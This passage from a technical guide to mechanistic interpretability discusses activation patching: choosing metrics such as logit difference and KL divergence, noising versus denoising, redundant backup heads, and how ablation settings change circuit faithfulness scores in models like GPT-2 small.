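| Corrupted | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| Patch A | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch B | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 |

A patch can increase the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by restoring the "Mary" logit or only by lowering the "John" logit. In the second case, the patch could have damaged the model, or suppressing "John" could be the component's actual function. Comparing against a third answer can help. If restoring an activation raises "Paris" relative to "Rome" but not relative to "Berlin", the activation probably carried no information about Paris.

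Log-probabilities are also worth reporting, since raw logits can all shift together. But log-probabilities need careful interpretation, because probabilities sum to 1. If only the logit for "John" falls, every other token becomes more probable, including "Mary".

False recovery also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Swapping the names reverses the answer, so a patch that only removes the model's preference counts as progress. If the corrupted prompt instead uses unrelated names and the model has no preference between "Mary" and "John", its logit difference is already near 0, so a patch that breaks the model shows almost no recovery.

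### Negative components and the case for KL divergence

Negative components also make it hard to judge a whole circuit. Suppose the helpful heads in a model add 5 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 3. A circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones scores 5, which looks better than the full model. A circuit that also leaves out helpful heads contributing 2 scores 3, which looks perfect because it matches the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

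KL divergence offers a partial solution, because it penalises any departure from the full model's output, including an improvement. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use it to search for a small part of the model whose output stays close to the full model's. They compared several metrics and found KL divergence the simplest and most robust to optimise, except on the Python docstring task. On IOI, their search could recover heads from the published circuit without any false positives. KL divergence also doesn't require choosing right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-token prediction.

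The cost is that KL divergence also tracks changes the experimenter may not care about. With the definition used by Zhang and Nanda, the effect of a patch simplifies to:

Σ P_clean(t) × (log P_patched(t) − log P_corrupted(t))

The KL divergence between the clean and patched outputs is the average change in log-probability over all tokens, weighted by each token's probability in the clean run. On clean IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives the indirect object an average probability of 0.48, so about half of the weight falls on other tokens. A patch that changes whether the model continues with a name or with "the" can therefore affect the KL divergence even if it has no effect on the choice between the names.

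KL divergence does not fully solve the problem of negative components either. In the example above, it would catch the circuit that scores 5, but it could miss the one that scores 3 if the missing helpful and harmful contributions cancel across all the logits.

KL divergence does not reliably find negative heads in a sweep. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", KL divergence detected all three name movers but neither negative name mover, under both symmetric token replacement (STR) and Gaussian noising (GN). Logit difference detected all five heads. But on the task of completing a date range with a later year, KL divergence with STR marked head 10.7 as harmful, while logit difference with STR did not.

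Some researchers prefer a bounded version of KL divergence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. It is symmetric in the two distributions and lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69), whereas KL divergence has no upper limit. The paper reports it with a margin recovery ratio.

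### Several possible answers, or several tokens

Some tasks have several right answers and several wrong ones. In the date-range task, for a war that begins in 1745, any two-digit ending above 45 is correct. *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of all the correct endings and subtracts those of the incorrect ones, a metric from earlier work by Michael Hanna and colleagues. Zhang and Nanda do the same with logits, subtracting the sum for earlier years from the sum for later years.

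If the metric sums logits instead of probabilities, adding 1 to every logit raises it by 9 without changing any of the model's predictions, because there are 54 two-digit numbers above 45 and only 45 below it, counting from 00. Taking the average logit of each group would fix this.

Two papers on multiple-choice settings use metrics that average logits over several answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten confidence classes, such as "Highly likely", and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the class that the model chose in the clean run. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options. Both also report a discrete measure. The confidence study counts how often the first output token differs from that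 of the clean run, and the persona study checks whether the correct option ranks first.

Answers that span several tokens are also harder to score. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* notes that almost all mechanistic interpretability literature uses single-token outputs. A common shortcut is to score only the first token, but this can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token.

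*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values from bar charts, scores the complete answer instead. The experimenter feeds the model the answer one token at a time, a procedure known as teacher forcing, and adds up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. The sum is the log-probability of the whole answer:

S(a) = Σ log P(aᵢ | prompt, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

The margin between two answers, S(right) − S(wrong), then replaces the logit difference, and the usual normalisation applies. Longer answers tend to have lower totals, but any length penalty that is the same in every run cancels out of the normalised score.

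*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* describes two ways to extend KL divergence to answers with multiple tokens. The first compares the patched and unpatched models at each token, always supplying the correct earlier tokens, and adds up the divergences. This takes little compute, but it measures only how well the patched model continues from a correct beginning. The second compares the distributions over entire answers. This accounts for the different beginnings the model might write, but it requires averaging over them, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long. The paper uses the first method for its addition experiments.

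### What several metrics add

Running the model takes most of the compute in a patching experiment, and calculating another metric from the same output adds very little. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend a large table with one row per experiment and one column per metric. At least one metric should be continuous and roughly linear in the logits. They consider agreement among metrics stronger evidence than any single metric, and they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

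They think the choice matters less in confirmatory experiments, where the circuit should either work or not and all metrics should agree. Accuracy is then a reasonable choice, since it measures whether the model gets the answer right. In an exploratory sweep, accuracy can be badly misleading. If many components each contribute a little, the one that happens to move the right answer into first place may appear responsible for the whole effect.

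Disagreements between metrics often have a specific explanation, which follows from the definitions:

| Pattern | What to suspect |
|---|---|
| Logit difference rises, but the logit of the right answer does not | The patch suppressed the wrong answer, perhaps by damaging the model |
| The log-probability of the right answer rises, but logit difference does not | The patch raised both answers |
| Logit difference changes, but probability barely does | The right answer is close to 0% or 100% |
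| The raw logit changes, but log-probability barely does | The leading logits all moved together |
| Logit difference recovers, but KL divergence stays high | The output still differs from the clean run in other ways |

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) gives a real example of a shared shift in the logits. Xu zeroed the outputs of nine attention heads in Pythia 1B, a small language model, and ran the model on 2,000 natural-text examples. The average logit of the correct next token fell from 12.19 to 9.19, and accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the cross-entropy loss, −log P(r), rose by only 0.05.

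The loss equals log Σ exp(z(u)) minus the logit of the correct token. If that logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the drop was therefore a shift that the correct token shared with its competitors, which a raw logit cannot show. This suggests a more modest reading than Xu's conclusion that the heads are important for the correct token and that later layers compensate in the rest of the output. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the heads matter. Xu's advice to report all three metrics is sound, but the example does not support the paper's claim that the target logit is more reliable than the loss.

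Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them are functions of the same logits. On a single prompt, probability, log-probability and cross-entropy loss must rank all patches in the same order, and their rankings can differ only after averaging over prompts. If the two names share nearly all of the probability, P(r) is approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−LD)), where LD is the logit difference. If the clean run gives the right answer a probability near 1, the KL effect is almost the same as the change in log P(r).

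Zhang and Nanda's IOI results show that metrics can agree and still miss the same heads. With STR on the second "John", logit difference and KL divergence detected the same seven heads, and probability detected six of them. All three metrics missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0, which appeared only when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the other two names. Comparing the metrics did not reveal the omission because it came from the corrupted prompt, which all three shared.

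Agreement between metrics helps rule out problems with a particular metric, such as the probability floor. A measurement taken inside the model can add further evidence because it does not depend on the final logits. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring a name mover head's attention to the indirect object, or the activation of a key neuron. These measurements still come from the same patched run, so they cannot make up for a poorly chosen prompt.

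## Patching in both directions

The landmark experiment copies clean activations into a corrupted run. The reverse experiment copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can give very different results.

| Direction | Source run (saved activations) | Destination run (overwritten activations) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Clean: "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Corrupted: "The Colosseum is in" | Which activations are enough to restore "Paris"? |
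| Noising | Corrupted: "The Colosseum is in" | Clean: "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Which activations does the model need to keep predicting "Paris"? |

Denoising tests sufficiency by patching a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt. If "Paris" returns, the patched activation carried enough information to restore it. Noising tests necessity by patching a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt. If "Paris" disappears, the other components could not produce it without the original activation. Both conclusions hold only for the chosen pair of prompts.

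The normalised score also means different things in the two directions. In a denoising sweep, a patch with no effect scores 0, but in a noising sweep the same formula gives it a score of 1. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and a noising patch lowers it from 4 to 3. The patched run keeps 83% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs and loses 17%, and a paper could report either figure as the effect.

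### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that neither result implies the other. Components A and B feed into component C, and only C affects the output. In the table, 1 stands for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one.

| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
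| Corrupted, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, noising either input breaks the output, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. Each input is necessary and neither is sufficient. The OR circuit reverses this: denoising either input restores the output, and noising either one does no harm. Patching C itself has an effect in both directions and in both circuits. (The original text has a slip in the noising half of the OR example, where it should read that only noising C breaks the output.)

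Noising A and denoising B put the two inputs in the same state, with A corrupted and B clean. The experiments differ only in the run that serves as the baseline. If f(a, b) is the output for given values of A and B, the two effects of A are:

noising effect = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)

denoising effect = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

The noising effect minus the denoising effect is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate, and 0 if the effects of A and B add up. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this additive case an ADDER gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In their toy model, one head contributes 1 to the output and another contributes 1.5, and patching in either direction finds both heads. A component with a much larger effect under noising therefore probably works jointly with others, while a much larger effect under denoising suggests that other components can do the same job.

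This comparison needs a metric that is roughly linear in the logits, because measuring in probability can make two purely additive heads look like an OR gate. Suppose the logit difference between two names is 0 in the corrupted run, and two heads each add 3 to it in the clean run. Patching either head changes the logit difference by 3 in both directions. But if the two names share nearly all the probability, denoising one head raises the probability of the right name from 50% to 95%, while noising one head lowers it only from 99.8% to 95%.

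### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

The toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", also from Heimersheim and Nanda, has a simple circuit. Head 0.0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1 then reads the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

| Patched activation | Noising | Denoising |
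|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | Breaks the answer | No effect |
| Embedding of "Peace" | Breaks the answer | No effect |
| Output of head 0.0 | Breaks the answer | No effect |
| Output of the neuron | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer |

The neuron acts as an AND gate because it needs both words. Restoring the head's output supplies "Nobel", but a random word is still in the place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's own output works because the model computed that value in the clean run, with both words and the head intact. A denoised activation always carries the results of the earlier clean computation.

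A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which all the relevant information passes. It does not show that earlier components are unimportant. A noising sweep finds all four parts of this circuit, because removing any one of them makes the answer wrong.

The same difference appears when the experimenter patches individual connections. Denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer, because the head then passes "Nobel" to the neuron without further patching. When the experimenter instead noises everything else, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean.

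If the corrupted prompt replaced only "Nobel", denoising would find the head, because "Peace" would already be in place and the head's output would supply all that was missing. Noising the embedding of "Peace" would have no effect, since both prompts contain that word. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that narrow contrasts help with both denoising, which tends to detect too little, and noising, which tends to detect too much.

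### Pairs in which both prompts have an answer

Necessity and sufficiency are harder to separate when the two prompts have different correct answers. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run promotes "Paris" and disrupts "Rome" at the same time. The experiment counts as denoising if the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one, and as noising if the Colosseum prompt is.

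*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies short and long time preferences in Qwen3-4B. The researchers denoised 160 prompt pairs in both directions, from short to long and from long to short. They note that, with their metrics, this gives the same results as noising and denoising in just one of these directions. They therefore treat disrupting one answer as recovering the other, and do not claim to have shown that a single circuit is both necessary and sufficient.

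The same reasoning partly fills a gap in the evidence from Zhang and Nanda, who only tested denoising. Their factual recall experiment with swapped subjects already used every prompt as both the clean and the corrupted input, so a noising sweep over those pairs would repeat the same patched runs. Exchanging the roles reverses the sign of every logit difference, but the signs cancel in the normalised score. The average share of the gap that each patch closes would therefore also be the same. Their experiments with Gaussian noise lack this symmetry, so those results might not carry over to noising.

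Comparing the two directions is informative only if the corrupted prompt does not elicit the behaviour. An example is an IOI sentence with three unrelated names.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

OR-like redundancy also occurs in real models, as with the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such heads as OR gates. They add that if a head contributes X to a logit, its backups restore only about 0.7X, so noising the head still changes the logit by about 0.3X.

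The figure of 0.7 comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023). In *The Hydra Effect*, they studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with activations from other prompts, then measured the direct effect of every later layer, which is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the model's original top answer. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

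Even incomplete compensation can distort a noising sweep. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and backups restore 70% of that effect when the head is noised. The head's measured effect is then 0.6, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.8 but has no backup, and it may fall short of a detection threshold. McGrath and colleagues raise a similar concern about automated searches that rank components by the effect of removing them.

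The 70% figure describes whole attention layers in one model, so it is not a general correction factor. Part of it also comes from weaker suppression by MLPs, which involves no backup head. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. They reject the rule that all late heads are 70% repaired.

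Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from other components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. On the IOI task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair to two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

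A more recent result is also consistent with compensation but does not establish it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares direct contributions with patching effects in two reward models, which score responses instead of generating text. The direct contributions did not predict the patching effects, with mean rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways may explain why the mismatch is larger than in text-generating models.

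Denoising avoids part of the problem. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching in any one of several redundant components can change a decision even if removing any one of them cannot. (The removal in this proof edits the model's weights, so it is related to noising but not identical.)

But denoising can miss backup heads. Unlike the inputs to an OR gate, which are both active in the clean run, a backup head may do little until another head fails, so its clean activation contains little to restore. This would explain why Zhang and Nanda's denoising sweeps with token replacement and logit difference found all three name movers when they replaced the first two names, but none of the eight backup name movers. To find backups, the experimenter can first remove the main heads, then look for components whose contribution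 grows.

### Four ways to test a circuit

When testing a whole circuit, the experimenter also chooses whether to patch the circuit or its complement (everything outside it). Miller and colleagues set out the four combinations and the result a good circuit should give in each. The last two columns of this table apply the tests to a circuit that includes A but wrongly omits B.

| Model input | Patched set | Activations copied in | Target | B missing from A AND B | B missing from A OR B |
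|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Circuit | Corrupted | Destroy performance | Passes | Fails |
| Corrupted | Circuit | Clean | Restore performance | Fails | Passes |
| Clean | Complement | Corrupted | Maintain performance | Fails | Passes |
| Corrupted | Complement | Clean | Maintain failure | Passes | Fails |

If a circuit includes A but omits B, tests of whether it restores or maintains performance reveal the omission when A and B feed an AND gate, because A cannot work without B. They do not reveal it when the gate is an OR, because A is enough by itself. To detect a missing OR input, the experimenter has to check that the behaviour disappears without the circuit, or that it stays absent when everything except the circuit is clean.

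Miller and colleagues summarize seven earlier works, of which four noise the complement and three denoise the circuit. They list none of the seven as using either of the tests that catch a missing OR input, although Wang and colleagues did look for omissions in other ways.

Restoring performance and maintaining it are also different tests, even though both compare the patched output with the full model's. Miller and colleagues note that when the experimenter copies clean activations into the circuit, the clean signal can also travel along connections outside it. Noising the complement is stricter if it covers every outside connection, since the clean signal can then flow only through the circuit. In the Nobel Peace Prize example, a claimed circuit containing only the neuron would pass the restoration test but fail when the experimenter noised everything else, because the neuron would no longer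 receive "Nobel".

### How often the directions disagree

Few studies run both directions on the same task and report how much the results overlap. Chen and colleagues did so for GPT-2 small on the IOI, date-range and grammatical agreement tasks. They used three automated methods to search for important edges (connections between components). They called edges found only by noising AND edges, those found only by denoising OR edges, and those found by both ADDER edges.

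ACDC, the search method of Conmy and colleagues, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. This suggests that about half of the edges found in each direction were missing from the other, though the estimate is rough because the proportions come from a chart of combined circuits. The disagreement also depends on the search method. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, found far more ADDER edges than AND or OR edges, so the two directions agreed more.

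The labels are uncertain. An edge just above the threshold in one direction and just below it in the other would count as an AND or OR edge even if its effects were nearly equal. The labels also depend on circuit size, because the larger circuit includes edges that the smaller one leaves out. Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size, which they found reduces mislabelling, but the equal sizing is still an assumption. Their denoising search also looks for any change from the corrupted output, so it can include edges that do not restore the clean answer.

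Follow-up tests on IOI gave the labels some support. Removing two AND edges into the same component did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. OR edges into a component also came almost entirely from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND edges usually came from heads of different classes.

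Chen and colleagues also built circuits by combining both directions and compared them with noising-only circuits of the same size. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more, which suggests that they omitted fewer redundant edges. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only circuits when found with ACDC or Edge Pruning, and more faithful when found with a gradient-based method. Circuits from denoising alone were less faithful. *CLUE* (2025) and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) later adopted the same labels.

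Patching in both directions can still miss some kinds of redundancy. Denoising finds every input of a three-input OR gate, but if a behaviour needs any two of three heads, patching one head at a time would miss all three in both directions. Noising one head leaves two working, so the behaviour survives, and denoising one head restores only that one, so the behaviour does not return.

Patching heads in pairs would reveal redundant heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but testing every group of three would take 487,344 runs per prompt pair. Automated searches such as ACDC test edges one at a time and leave the unimportant ones corrupted as they continue. In an OR gate with two inputs, a noising search discards the first input it tests and keeps the other, so the order of testing determines which input stays in the circuit.

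### Naming the direction

Papers use several names for the two directions, and some of the names have more than one meaning.

| Name | Source → destination | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Clean → corrupted | Some authors mean only the version with Gaussian noise |
| Resample ablation | Corrupted → clean in Heimersheim and Nanda's table of methods | Miller and colleagues use it for both directions |
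| Noisy-to-clean patching | Corrupted → clean in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* | It sounds like cleaning up a noisy run, which would be denoising |
| Interchange intervention | Either | Papers that use this term call the destination the "base" |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term "causal tracing". Nadaf's software documentation describes its noising mode more clearly, with the preferred response as the target and the dispreferred response as the source. A paper can identify both runs in one sentence, such as "we copied activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run", and then state whether a score of 1 means full recovery or no damage.

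## What to patch and what to replace it with

Besides choosing a direction, the experimenter must decide which part of the model to overwrite and what to replace it with. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation in terms of six choices. The last column of the table shows the settings Wang and colleagues used when they found that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
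|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, MLPs, neurons, sparse features, or a head's query, key and value inputs | Attention heads |
| Component type | Node, edge or branch | Node |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, an activation from another prompt, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions or specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Noising or denoising | Noising |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

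Researchers also have to choose a metric. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit often received a very different faithfulness score when these settings changed slightly.

### Granularity

Experiments can patch anything from whole layers to single neurons or features. An experimenter can also patch an attention head's query, key and value inputs separately to see which of them an earlier component affects. The query and key inputs determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what information it moves.

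Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from attention heads and MLP blocks and then from individual MLP neurons. For each task, they built a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and kept the units that appeared in at least half of the circuits. With one of their two search methods, these shared units made up a median of 88.6% of a single example's circuit when the units were heads and blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

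The coarser circuits, made of heads and MLP blocks, were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. With the same search method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron-level circuits were much more specific. A coarse circuit can therefore pass a necessity test even if the model needs most of its parts for many tasks.

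### Nodes, edges and paths

A node is a component, such as an attention head, and an edge is a connection from one component to another. A path, or branch, is a complete route through the model. Suppose the output of component A can reach the model's output by three routes:

- A → output
- A → B → output
- A → B → C → output

Suppose node A affects the output directly, through B, and through B and then C. Patching A changes all three routes. Patching the edge from A to B changes the two routes through B but not the direct one. Patching the path from A through B to C changes only the third route. To do this, the experimenter computes B twice, once with the patched A and once with the original, and passes the patched version only to C.

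Finer interventions take more compute. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLPs, but 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. A full sweep over edges would take about 200 times as many runs as a sweep over nodes. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues omit path-level tests from their experiments because such tests are often intractable.

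The term "path patching" does not always mean patching complete paths. According to Miller and colleagues, the version Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit is equivalent to edge patching between attention heads, with the MLPs treated as part of the connections.

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the same terms used to define it. A circuit specified as a set of edges needs an edge-level test, and a circuit specified at certain token positions needs a test that distinguishes positions. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but tested it at the level of nodes.

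### What each replacement removes

A transformer has no built-in "off" value for a component, so every ablation has to replace the component's activation with some other value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common options and proposes a new one, optimal ablation. Li and Janson use "resample" for an activation from a random prompt and "counterfactual" for one from a matched prompt, while Miller and colleagues call both "resample ablation".

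| Replacement | Value written in | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | All of the component's information, including what is the same for every prompt | A value the model may never meet in normal use |
| Mean | The average over a set of prompts | What varies across the set | What the set has in common, though the average may not resemble any real activation |
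| Resample | The activation from a random prompt | What is particular to the current prompt | What the prompts share, plus details of the wrong prompt |
| Counterfactual | The activation from a matched corrupted prompt | What differs between the two prompts | What the pair shares, plus the corrupted prompt's version of the rest |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | What varies across the set | Whatever fixed value best suits the rest of the model |

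Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do harm by deleting information the model needs or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model distinguishes two inputs using only one component. If the replacement carries no information, the best the model can do is give each answer a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of about 0.69 from its normal output. If the experimenter instead copies in the activation from the other input, this false information makes the model give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the divergence is infinite.

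In an ordinary patching experiment, the experimenter inserts this information deliberately, because the activation from the Colosseum prompt is supposed to promote "Rome". The added information becomes a problem when the goal is only to measure how much the model's performance drops without a component.

Optimal ablation tries to measure that loss with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces component A with the constant

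a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

where M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its output when a replaces the component's value, and L is the loss, here KL divergence. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its loss is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best constant.

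On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation, and 33% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing. They also ranked components by each method, and the rank correlation with counterfactual patching was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

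The loss is low partly because the constant was trained to minimize it. Li and Janson acknowledge that a trained constant may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but they consider this unlikely for complex tasks. A result from optimal ablation is therefore best read as the least damage that removing a component could do. The method is also impractical with searches such as ACDC, because the best constants depend on the circuit and the experimenter would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit.

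A less obvious complication of mean ablation is the choice of prompts to average over. IOI prompts differ in length, so only the longest prompt in a dataset may reach the last position. The mean at that position is then that prompt's own activation, which contains the information about the prompt that ablation is meant to remove. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. A paper that uses mean ablation should therefore state which prompts it averaged over, how many it used, and whether it computed a separate mean for each position.

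### The IOI circuit under other settings

Miller and colleagues repeated the test of the IOI circuit with different settings. They kept the noising direction and overwrote everything outside the circuit, as Wang and colleagues had done, but varied three of the other choices:

- Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes.
- Resampling from prompts with three unrelated names gave lower scores than using the mean over such prompts. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
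- Ablating at all token positions gave consistently lower scores than ablating at the positions specified by the circuit.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%, compared with the original 87%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges. The combination closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, with edges and specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

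The higher score for edges is surprising because the edge-level test overwrites more of the model. Both tests replace the outputs of all components outside the circuit, but the edge-level test also replaces the unlisted connections between components inside the circuit. The higher score suggests that, on balance, those connections pushed the model away from the correct answer.

Edge ablation sometimes scores lower than component ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this result under zero ablation for models with at least 410 million parameters. These models' accuracy was 35–90% when the researchers zeroed components and at most 0.5% when they zeroed edges.

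Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With the whole model mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. With resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%. The replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. A score of 0% here therefore does not mean that the circuit did nothing. (The circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find everything the task needs, so the result does not contradict their hypothesis.)

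### A circuit with two correct answers

In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit, so it is hard to tell which setting is right. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program instead of training. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs the proportion of x's among the tokens so far. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

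X-Proportion has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. That head receives an edge directly from the input, and the model uses only each token's position from this edge.

Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement value:

1. Under zero ablation, the edge no longer carries the positions. The head needs them, so the edge belongs to the circuit.
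2. Under resampling, the edge carries an activation from another input at the same position. The third token is still marked as third, so the output does not change and the edge does not belong.

Conmy and colleagues tested three automated search methods on this model, all of which used or approximated resampling. But they defined the correct circuit as the edges required under zero ablation, and the searches did not fully recover it. Miller and colleagues redefined it as the edges required under resampling, and adapted two of the searches, which had worked on nodes, to work on edges. All three searches then recovered the circuit perfectly.

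The original scores had therefore penalised the searches for omitting an edge that their interventions could not detect. The same problem can affect any benchmark that compares newly discovered circuits with a published one. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for estimating the importance of components and found a related effect. Gradient-based methods that did well when evaluated by patching between prompts did much worse when evaluated by zero ablation.

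### Should researchers still prefer patching?

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching between prompts rather than ablating in most cases. Zhang and Nanda also favour ordinary prompts, and they extend their concern about unnatural inputs to ablations. The X-Proportion example shows a drawback of this advice without refuting it. Resampling misses an edge the model depends on, because that edge carries the same positions for every input.

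Miller and colleagues treat the choice of ablation as a choice of task. They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that determines that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if the circuit only needs to select the right name once the model is set to output one.

In a trained model, however, zero ablation does not measure that wider task cleanly. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested circuits by replacing everything outside them. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled activations. Many components outside the circuit lower the predicted token's logit, and zeroing them removes this effect. The logit can then end up higher than in the intact model, even if the circuit is incomplete.

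*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing sets of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When all other heads were set to zero, a set labelled "Near-zero" was the most faithful on several languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. High faithfulness under zero ablation may therefore result only from removing interference, so removing the circuit itself is a useful check.

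Replacing an activation with its mean over general text is a compromise, since it also removes information that all the prompts for a task share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation and reports that it gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. The paper also lists earlier objections that a mean can take the model out of distribution, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation the model depends on.

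The first objection partly applies to patching too. Li and Janson point out that activations within a model largely determine one another, so changing almost any of them creates a combination the model would not normally produce. An activation from the Colosseum prompt is ordinary by itself, but not alongside activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Using closely matched prompts reduces this mismatch but does not eliminate it.

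For a narrow question, such as how the model chooses between two names, patching between prompts still seems preferable. For a broader question, mean activations over general text or optimal ablation seems a better starting point than zeros, with a second replacement value as a check.

### When the replacement value matters most

Several recent papers have repeated an experiment with a second replacement value. The choice often made little difference when they removed only a few components:

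- *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6.
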